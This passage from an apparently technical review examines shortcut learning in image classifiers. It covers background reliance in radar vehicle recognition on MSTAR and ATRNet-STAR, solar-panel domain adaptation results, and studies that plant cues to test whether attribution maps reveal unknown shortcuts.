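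However, they don't show which details were responsible. The blur has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, so it leaves less than 1% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, 29% in those that repeat every 8 and 73% in those that repeat every 16. If Kasmi and colleagues applied it after shrinking the images, it also removed most of the contrast of the gridlines between modules, which repeat every 5 to 8 pixels. The improvement could therefore come from ignoring fine noise, the module grid, or both. Training a series of networks, each without one scale, would separate these explanations. The study also lacks a network trained with wavelet perturbation but no blur, so the perturbation's own contribution is unclear.

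### Using unlabelled images from the new provider

Kasmi and colleagues tested four domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled images from the new provider during training. DeepCORAL makes the statistics of the network's internal features match across the two providers. The other three, ADDA, RevGrad and WDGRL, train the network against a second network that either distinguishes the two providers' features or measures how far apart they are.

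| Method | Recall on IGN | False positive rate on IGN | F1 on IGN | F1 on Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCORAL | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| ADDA | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| RevGrad | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| WDGRL | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Blur and wavelet perturbation | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

WDGRL is better than the preferred remedy in almost every respect. It found 58% of the panels, compared with the preferred remedy's 47%, with nearly the same rate of false alarms, and its performance on Google images barely fell. Kasmi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that WDGRL is more reliable than their own method, though they write in the abstract that their approach can close the gap with such techniques.

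They also suggest ADDA for operators who most want to avoid missing panels. That is bad advice, because ADDA wrongly flagged 91% of the IGN images without panels and has the same F1 as answering "panel" for every image, which requires no classifier.

Kasmi and colleagues argue that blurring is simpler and needs no images from the new provider. It is simpler, but as they point out, anyone who deploys a model on new images already has those images, even if nobody has labelled them.

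## Removing the object or the background in radar images of vehicles

The solar-panel experiments altered whole images. Researchers who classify vehicles in radar images have instead removed either the vehicle or the ground around it, retrained networks on what was left, and tested those networks in new places. They found that some classifiers rely on the background and lose accuracy because of it, although most of the failure on new images has other causes.

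### Radar chips and the MSTAR benchmark

Synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A pixel is bright where the ground or an object reflects the pulses strongly. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it where it blocks the pulses. The ground around it produces a grainy pattern that radar researchers call clutter. Researchers cut the image into small crops called chips, each with one vehicle, and train networks to identify the vehicle's type.

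More than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, a US collection of radar images from the 1990s, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). MSTAR contains ten types of military vehicles, including tanks, personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Each image chip is 128 pixels (about 38 metres) wide, so even the largest vehicle covers only about 2% of it. In the standard test, networks train on chips taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle) and classify chips taken at 15°, now with about 99% accuracy.

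Part of that score may come from the ground. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the echo. They found that the brightness of vehicles relative to their surroundings differed between vehicle types and followed much the same pattern in the training and test chips. A classifier can therefore use the ground as a clue to vehicle type in the test, but that clue may not work elsewhere. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that radar researchers warned about this as early as 2004, but the collection details that might explain it are not public.

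### Dividing the credit among vehicle, shadow and ground

Li and colleagues estimated how much eight networks relied on the ground. They divided each chip into vehicle, shadow and ground clutter, using outlines computed from 3D models of the vehicles. Three regions give only eight combinations of visible and hidden regions, so they could calculate each region's exact Shapley value for the network's raw score on the correct vehicle type. They filled hidden regions with faint noise rather than black, because the shadow is already so dark that black would hardly change it.

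Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the total, and more than the vehicle in four of the eight networks. Four of them show the range:

| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

All eight networks scored between 93% and 98% on the MSTAR test chips. The most accurate network also had the largest clutter share, so choosing by test accuracy would have selected the one that depended most on the background.

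Li and colleagues also rescaled the clutter so that its brightness relative to the vehicle no longer differed systematically between vehicle types. The clutter's share fell, which supports their explanation, but it stayed substantial in the larger networks. They suspect that these networks also recognise the texture of the ground.

As with the aircraft on concrete, a clutter share of 50% does not mean that accuracy would halve on different ground. In all eight networks, the vehicle and the clutter contributed more together than separately, whereas the aircraft and the concrete could substitute for each other. The networks may combine information from the vehicle and the clutter. But the training set contained no images like a vehicle surrounded by noise, and the same pattern would appear if the networks handled such images badly.

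Studies using attribution maps disagree about how much the ground matters. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) concluded that a network trained on MSTAR used only the vehicle, not the clutter around it. A 2018 study that Shaya cites used Grad-CAM on another MSTAR network and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. The two networks may really have differed in their use of clutter. But Grad-CAM's coarse grid is poorly suited to showing that clutter plays no role. On these chips, each cell in the last layer of a standard ResNet spans 9.6 metres of ground, about the length of the longest vehicle.

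### Hiding the ground from a trained network

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, took a more direct approach. They trained a network on whole MSTAR chips, then blacked out regions of the test chips and counted how many it still got right:

| Visible in the test chips | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
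| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, nearly as much as hiding the vehicle. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network can't recognise these vehicles without the grass around them.

However, networks can learn to recognise the vehicles well without the background. The 2018 study cut the vehicles out along their outlines, trained a network on the cut-outs and reached 97.2% accuracy. Shaya reached 98.5% with a looser crop, a square of 64 × 64 pixels around the vehicle.

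These results are compatible because they measure different things. Belloni and colleagues measured how one trained network's accuracy changed when black replaced the ground. The fall in accuracy reflects both the network's reliance on the clutter and the effect of testing it on images unlike any in its training data. Shaya and the 2018 study used retraining controls, which train and test a network on the same kind of cropped chip, so the black surround also appears in training. A retraining control measures how much information about the vehicle type a region contains, but not whether a network trained on whole chips uses that information.

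The scores for individual vehicles suggest that unfamiliar input did affect the network. With only the vehicle visible, it correctly classified 99% of the anti-aircraft guns and 88% of the bulldozers, but between 3% and 36% of every other type. Belloni and colleagues infer that the network recognises the anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle alone. But a network that labelled most bright objects on a black background as anti-aircraft guns could also score 99% on that type. With only the clutter visible, the network correctly classified 97% of the chips of one truck. Belloni and colleagues consider a similar explanation for this result, that the network may default to this truck when it has low confidence. A table of the misclassifications would show which explanation is right in each case.

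A better way to test whether a classifier relies on the ground is to replace it with different real ground. Shaya cites a 2023 study in which this lowered accuracy to between 50% and 60%. The edges of the pasted patches might have caused some of the errors. But the network had trained on grass, not black rectangles, so this is better evidence that MSTAR classifiers depend on the ground, and that blacking it out exaggerates how much they do.

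### Retraining without the vehicle

Shaya asked whether the problem persists in ATRNet-STAR, a newer benchmark. Liu and colleagues built it by recording 40 types of civilian vehicle from a drone in city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare-soil settings. They intended this variety to avoid the link between vehicle and background found in MSTAR.

Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network that had already learned from everyday photographs, on several versions of the chips. One version had a black square over the vehicle, and another had everything outside the square blacked out. The square had the same size on every chip in a given test, so it couldn't reveal how large the vehicle was. Its position could still give something away, because vehicles in ATRNet-STAR aren't centred. As a check, Shaya trained another network on a plain map of where the square was, without any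 radar image. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Visible in training and testing | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Position of the square only | not needed | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10.0% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the background-only network received only a 16-pixel-wide frame along the edges of the chip, at least 14 metres from the centre of the vehicle, and still classified the vehicle type correctly nearly three quarters of the time. A smaller square, which left more ground visible close to the vehicle, raised accuracy only slightly, to 74.9%. So the information that identifies the vehicle type is spread throughout the clutter. On ATRNet-STAR, the position of the square can't explain the result, since position alone gives only 5.2% accuracy.

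(Adding background to the vehicle made little difference to Shaya's scores on MSTAR. By contrast, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that two older networks did worse on MSTAR the more background they saw.)

The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR probably overstates how much a type of ground reveals about a type of vehicle, because the background-only network may often have recognised a particular patch of ground from training. The radar recorded every view in four polarisations (different orientations of the radio wave), which the benchmark counts as separate chips. The official test divides these chips at random, so the same vehicle on the same patch of ground can appear in both the training and the test set. Shaya trained on about 30% of all the chips. If they were selected at random, the chance that they included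 at least one of the other three polarisations of a test chip's view is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Part of a vehicle's shadow may also have remained visible. At a depression angle of 15°, a car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow 5.6 metres long, but the black square reached only 5 or 6 metres from the centre of the vehicle. Shadows reveal a vehicle's shape, and the 2018 study reached 77.0% on MSTAR from shadows alone.

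The label "vehicle only" is also inexact. The square for ATRNet-STAR was 80 pixels wide, but a typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 × 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the square was outside the box, and most of that was ground.

### Does a radar foundation model rely less on the background?

A network that has learned from radar images might be expected to pay more attention to the vehicle than one that has learned from photographs. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, a foundation model whose developers pretrained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the model fill them in. Shaya then trained it further on the same chips as ConvNeXt:

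| Test and visible area | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |

The two models are about equally accurate on whole chips, but SARATR-X scores 4 to 6 points higher when given only the background. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. This may be because it learned a lot about ground texture from being trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images, though Shaya hasn't tested this.

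The experiment shows only that pretraining on radar images does not stop a model from learning the shortcut. The background-only SARATR-X was trained on chips without vehicles, so its score measures how much it can extract from the ground when it has nothing else to use. The version trained on whole chips might use the ground more or less than ConvNeXt does, and testing both whole-chip networks on vehicles pasted onto different ground would show which. The comparison also involved only one foundation model with one training recipe, and Shaya enlarged the chips to suit it.

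### When the scene changes

Neither benchmark's standard test shows whether the shortcut does any harm, because the same ground appears in training and testing. ATRNet-STAR also has an official scene-change test, in which networks train on sandstone and bare soil and then classify vehicles in the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya repeated the controls with ConvNeXt:

| Visible in training and testing | Training scenes | New scenes | Points lost |
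|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% | 74.0 |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% | 63.9 |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% | 68.7 |
| Position of the square only | 6.9% | 5.2% | 1.7 |

The background cues the network learned are nearly useless in new scenes, where they identify vehicles little better than the position of the square does. This suggests that leftover shadows were not the main source of the earlier background-only scores, although shadows are harder to make out among trees and buildings.

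The background also causes part of the failure. A network that is given the whole chip does 8 points worse in new scenes than one that is given only the square, even though the chip contains everything in the square. It does worse in all three new scenes. SARATR-X follows the same pattern, scoring 16.8% on whole chips and 26.1% on the square.

But the background would explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 74 points, and removing the background recovered 8 of them, or about 11%. A network trained and tested only on the pixels inside the square still lost 64 points. If an agency confirmed the shortcut and retrained its classifier without it, the new classifier would still misidentify more than two thirds of the vehicles.

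The exact share is uncertain because Shaya measured the 96.8% on a tenth of the training chips, held out to decide when to stop training. Most of these would have had near-copies among the remaining chips, so the true loss from changing scenes is probably smaller than 74 points. If accuracy on properly separate chips from the training scenes were 85%, for example, the network would have lost 62 points and recovered 13% of them. The ground left inside the square may have done further harm, so a tighter crop might recover more. In the official tests by Liu and colleagues, the best network on ordinary radar images includes a component that separates the vehicle from the clutter. Its accuracy was still low at 33.6%, but about twice the 16.5% of their own ConvNeXt. The two networks differ in other ways too, so suppressing the clutter may not explain the whole gain.

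Much of the remaining failure probably comes from changes in how the vehicle itself looks. Liu and colleagues describe two effects. A building or tree between the radar and the vehicle can put it in shadow and weaken its echoes. A tall object behind the vehicle can also appear on top of it, an effect called layover, because radar places each echo by its distance and the top of a tree is closer to the radar than its base. Blacking out the surroundings doesn't undo either effect. Liu and colleagues illustrate both with measurements of one car in three scenes, but nobody has worked out how much of the lost accuracy these effects explain.

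The direction the vehicles face is unlikely to be the main cause of the low accuracy in the new scenes. The radar recorded vehicles at every 5° of rotation in the city but only at every 30° in the training scenes, so a network would have to classify many city vehicles from directions it had never seen. However, the factory data have the same 30° spacing as the training scenes, and accuracy there is barely higher than in the city (32.5% against 30.2% with only the square visible).

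The background matters more when the new scene is less cluttered. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on three MSTAR vehicle types in one grassland and tested them in two others. A-ConvNet scored 69.1% on whole chips and 85.3% after an automatic filter removed the clutter and shadow, which closed about half the gap to a perfect score. In an open meadow, few objects can hide the vehicle or appear on top of it, so its own appearance probably changes less and the background accounts for more of the error.

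However, the filter lowered A-ConvNet's accuracy from 98.1% to 94.9% on the standard ten-vehicle test, where the ground is the same in training and testing. Some of that loss may come from the missing shadows, which contain information about a vehicle's shape.

### A cause that no image region would reveal

A new depression angle can also ruin a classifier's accuracy. This doesn't explain the failures in new scenes, because the training and test sets there both cover all four angles in the dataset. But a radar on another aircraft, or on the same aircraft at a different height, may well view vehicles from an angle missing from the training data.

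Shaya measured the effect by training networks on some angles and testing them on others, always with 230 chips per vehicle type. For networks trained at a single angle, the results were:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
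| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

(Scores at the training angle come from held-out training chips, so they may be somewhat flattering.)

Across all the combinations of angles, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya concludes that this gap largely determines accuracy. The gap is clearly important, but accuracy still ranged from 37% to 73% when it was 15°, and the lowest of those scores were all for chips taken at 60°.

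Shadows on level ground change length fastest at shallow angles, although Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the brightest reflections all change fastest at steep ones. An object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(θ), where θ is the depression angle. The shadow shrinks from 3.7h to 1.7h between 15° and 30°, but only from 1.0h to 0.6h between 45° and 60°. Layover fits Shaya's suggestion better. It shifts the top of an object towards the radar by about h × tan(θ), which grows from 0.3h to 0.6h between 15° and 30° and from 1.0h to 1.7h between 45° and 60°.

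Adding training angles didn't help when the total number of chips stayed the same, because each angle had fewer chips. More chips at an angle far from the test angle may not help much either. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt at 15° on about three times as many chips as Shaya used, and it reached 21.3% accuracy at 60°, compared with Shaya's 22.4%. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differed.

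An attribution map that scores image regions could easily fail to reveal this cause. A network trained on images taken at 15° may base its answer for a 60° image entirely on the vehicle and still be wrong, because the vehicle's bright points have moved. The map would correctly highlight the vehicle, and an analyst might conclude that nothing was wrong. The network lacks training images from the new angle, and no region of the new image corresponds to that gap.

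The viewing angle can itself become a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and on 10 other types only at 15°. At 60°, accuracy on those 10 types was 9.0%, down from 22.4% when no type had training chips at that angle. In about 98% of the errors, the networks chose one of the 30 types they had seen at 60°, compared with 77% if wrong answers were random. Shaya interprets this as a sign that the networks treat the look of a steep view as evidence for those 30 types. This cue is spread over the whole chip, including the vehicle, so blacking out the background would not remove it.

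Operators normally know the angle at which the radar recorded each image, so they can find this problem without an attribution method. Shaya proposes that they compare that angle with the training angles for each vehicle type and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

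## Planted shortcuts: whether attribution finds a flaw nobody has named

Shaya already suspected the background of the radar chips, and so knew which part of the image to black out. An analyst whose crop classifier has just started to fail often has no such suspicion and hopes to form one from attribution maps. To test whether this works, researchers need classifiers with a known flaw. In one case, they found a shortcut by accident and confirmed it by editing images. In others, they planted one by adding a cue to the training images of a single class and checking that the classifier had learned to use it.

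### A watermark on horse photographs

The accidental shortcut was in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that statistically summarises the small patterns in an image. Both were very accurate on horses. The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted a copyright watermark in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had one.

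The researchers then used the maps to decide what to edit in the images. Cutting the watermark out of horse photographs greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's horse score but hardly changed the network's. Pasting the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits established that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark.

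It took people looking at individual maps to find the watermark, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image in the class and shrink the maps to the same small size.
2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and store the results in a table S.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps formed k completely separate groups, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the first k small ones suggests k groups.
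4. Divide the maps into groups using the matching eigenvectors, and show examples of each group to a person.

SpRAy found four groups of maps for the horse photographs. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted the watermark, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. SpRAy probably put the watermark maps into two groups because it compares maps position by position.

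SpRAy also found a problem with aeroplanes that the team had missed when they looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes. The clustering separated out a group of aeroplane maps with high scores along the image borders, where software had padded the photographs to make them square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. When the team changed the padding method, the network's output changed considerably. An overhead classifier could learn a similar cue, because tiles from the edge of a satellite scene often contain an empty strip.

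### A planted background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a much larger cue. They pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

Adebayo and colleagues drew maps with 15 attribution methods and compared each map with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a second, more lenient ideal map, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. They conclude that the methods can identify the background cue.

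The lenient scores are weaker evidence than they look because each method was compared partly with its own output. The researchers made the second ideal map by weighting the first one by the method's attribution for a background without an animal. One method scored 0.075 against the first map and 0.98 against the second. The test also didn't include a network that ignored backgrounds, so it can't show whether the attribution maps would have looked different without the shortcut.

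In the same study, the researchers also drew attribution maps of small pictures of clothes for two networks, one trained on clothes and one trained on handwritten digits. With integrated gradients, the two sets of maps had a visual similarity of 0.69, although the correlation between their pixel rankings was −0.003. A map of new imagery can therefore look sensible even when the network has never learned anything about such images. This is expected with a black baseline, because the black surroundings of a shirt score zero for both networks.

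### Tags, stripes and blur

In both cases, the cue was visible in the images the researchers inspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each task, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

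They checked, without using attribution, whether a network relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class, then measured the share that switched to that class. They counted a network as reliant if the share was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared maps from the two kinds of network, again using the similarity index. They treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. For bone age, the average scores were:

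| Comparison | Gradients | Gradients averaged over noisy copies | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's map and the tag's true position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network's map and the tag's true position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and clean networks' maps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Reliant network's map and the truly blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

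(Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps barely change when the weights of the upper layers are randomised, so its high scores deserve little trust.)

The maps are of limited help to a user who already suspects the tag. Maps from a network that relies on the tag do resemble the tag's position, but maps from a clean network resemble it nearly as much. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored higher for the clean network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). One possible reason is that the ideal map is blank except for a small tag, so any map that is faint almost everywhere will resemble it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. Adding the tag to other images and counting how many answers change is a much better test.

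If nobody suspects the tag, the user may only inspect images without it, as in the third row. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the user. The numbers don't quite support this, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale and means the two networks' maps did differ. Two clean networks with different random starting weights might differ just as much, and the researchers could have measured this because they trained five networks of each kind. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and in practice the user has no clean network to compare with.

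The maps did worst on the blurred background, even when compared with its true position, scoring from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. Another table in the paper's appendix seems to report the same comparison for bone age but gives scores from 0.49 to 0.92, with no explanation for the difference. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yilun Zhou and others that also found attribution ineffective for cues that are hard to see.

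*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing different types of method on this task.

### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested in both studies whether people could spot the flawed network. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants more firmly rejected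 models with other faults, such as wrong training labels, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong.

A model with a shortcut may make no visible mistakes until the images change, so predictions are no help in spotting it. The 2022 study tested this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

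| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people more cautious about the flawed model, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 means undecided. Telling people about the shortcut made no further difference to those who saw maps. Only the participants who knew about the shortcut and saw concept scores tended to reject the model. A concept score measures how strongly the class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures with a hospital tag, so the user must already have thought of the tag.

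These results may underestimate what a specialist could do with the maps. Of the 200 participants, 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and none had the weeks that an agency might spend diagnosing a failing classifier.

### Tables that summarise many maps

With later tools, users don't have to look at maps one by one. Hinns and Martens developed two that group evidence by the object's name instead of its position. This addresses SpRAy's main weakness, since SpRAy could split a watermark that appears in any of four corners into four groups.

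The first is the counterfactual frequency table, introduced in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024). A segmentation model divides each image into named parts, such as "grass" or "zebra". A program then edits one part at a time, by blurring it, shifting its colour or painting something else over it, and reruns the classifier. The table lists how often editing each kind of part changed the predicted class.

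Hinns and Martens gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own background colour and trained a network on the coloured images. Changing the background to the next digit's colour changed the network's answer in 100% of images. This confirms that a planted shortcut can show up in the table, but not that the table can be used to find an unknown one, because the program edited only the background and the researchers had chosen an edit that exactly matched the cue they had planted.

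The second tool, the segment attribution table, uses attribution maps instead of edits. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, compute the mean score of the pixels in each named part, and then average over all images that contain the part:

mean score = (sum of the attribution scores in the part) / (number of pixels in the part)

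One test used a classifier for horses and zebras, with watermarks planted in random corners of the zebra photographs. The watermark had a mean score of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. It therefore ranked first in the table even though its position varied, which would have been difficult for SpRAy to handle.

However, both tables can only list parts that the segmentation model can find and name. Hinns and Martens point out that models trained on COCO, a popular dataset with 133 labels, can't detect a watermark, so the user has to ask for one. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tried an older method that segments images automatically without naming the parts. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

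Averaging over pixels also favours small cues. Suppose a watermark covers 1% of an image and receives 10% of the total attribution, and the classifier's response to haze spreads the other 90% over the rest of the image. The watermark's mean score is then 11 times that of the rest, although the haze contributes nine times as much in total.

### Clustering on fainter cues

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, gave SpRAy a harder test. They used five sets of images, each with a cue that mostly matched the class. For four of the sets, they made two versions that differed in how the cue was distributed between the classes, for a total of nine. They then tried to use SpRAy to work out which images had the cue:

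| Task | Cue | Versions with usable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 0 of 2 |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals | 1 of 2 |
| Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 |

Even the watermark caused trouble when every image had it and only its opacity varied. In the version that worked, only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

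The tissue images are the closest parallel to satellite data, because the cue is a tint that the laboratory's equipment leaves over the whole picture. In the version where SpRAy failed, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. The network reached 99.0% accuracy on validation images with the same imbalance, but only 55.3% on a test set divided equally among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 9.2%. SpRAy grouped together a few images in which a black bar covered part of the tissue, but it did not reveal the tint. An analyst could easily have removed those images and believed the problem was solved.

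Delzer and Bender needed a lot of trial and error even though they knew what they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have done the same. But they deliberately made the task hard by using only 1,000 images for most versions, with about ten in each of the rarest groups, so a mapping agency with a large archive might find clearer groups.

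They also compared five ways to correct the flawed networks. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent, with the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions. In this method, a program edits each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label. The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, because the teacher only has to recognise the class.

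This may be a better way to deal with unknown cues than inspecting maps, but the results for the colour tint are mixed. In one version, the method raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. In the other, average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The teacher network was trained on balanced images, which a real user would not have. Bender is also one of the method's developers.

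### Cues that spread inside the network

Attribution methods that work on a late layer, such as Grad-CAM, have a further problem, because a cue's influence doesn't stay where the cue was. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this using the task of telling landbirds from waterbirds and a similar one with cars, in which the surroundings predict the class. They ran each network on an original image and on a copy without the cue. Then they repeated the original run, but at one layer replaced the internal values at the cue's position with those from the copy. They measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

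W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the copy)

Suppose the class score is 8 with a lake behind the bird and 3 without it. If replacing the lake's values at an early layer lowers the score to 4, then W = (8 − 4) / (8 − 3) = 0.8, so most of the lake's influence was still at its original position. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.5, W is 0.1.

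In 86% to 93% of the cases they studied, W fell to a low value and stayed there. The median point at which this happened was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and the task. Beyond it, the lake still affects the answer, but largely through values stored at other positions, such as those of the bird. (The paper's subtitle refers to cues that classifiers use "after they are removed", but this means removal from the internal values. A cue that is missing from the image itself can't have any influence.)

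Wang and Lu did not test attribution methods, but their result suggests that a late-layer map could highlight the bird when the evidence came from the lake. The seal detector's maps had the same weakness with the surrounding ice. Wang and Lu's method can't search for unknown shortcuts, because the user has to supply the cue's outline.

### Cues with no place on the map

None of these experiments used satellite or aerial images, where many of the likely shortcuts, such as sensor noise, haze and file compression, affect every pixel, as the tint did in the tissue images. Suppose an agency trains a classifier to find flooded fields, and most of its flood images come from one company that flies after storms and compresses its files heavily. The classifier may learn to treat heavy compression as a sign of flooding. But the compression also alters the flooded fields, so an attribution map could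 highlight those fields and appear to show that the classifier recognizes floods.

Maps that separate an image by scale can help with some of these cues. Kasmi and colleagues, for example, used them to trace part of the solar-panel failure to fine detail. But compression and sensor noise can both affect the finest details, so such a map may not distinguish between the two causes.

Operators of overhead classifiers have one advantage over the participants in the user studies, because image files usually come with records of the sensor, date, provider and processing. The agency could tabulate each of these against the labels and see that most flood images came from one company. It could then apply the test that Adebayo and colleagues used to verify their planted cues, by compressing 500 images of dry fields that the classifier had labelled correctly. If 300 of them switched to "flooded", the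 classifier would be sensitive to compression. To rule out a general loss of accuracy, the agency should also check that compressed images of flooded fields don't switch to "dry" just as often.

Shaya's experiment with viewing angles in effect planted a shortcut of this kind in radar images, but it didn't use attribution maps. A direct test of attribution would be easy. Researchers could compress the training images of one land-cover class, confirm that a classifier had learned the compression cue, and give the classifier's attribution maps to analysts who don't know what the researchers changed.

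## Measures and theorems on whether an attribution can be trusted

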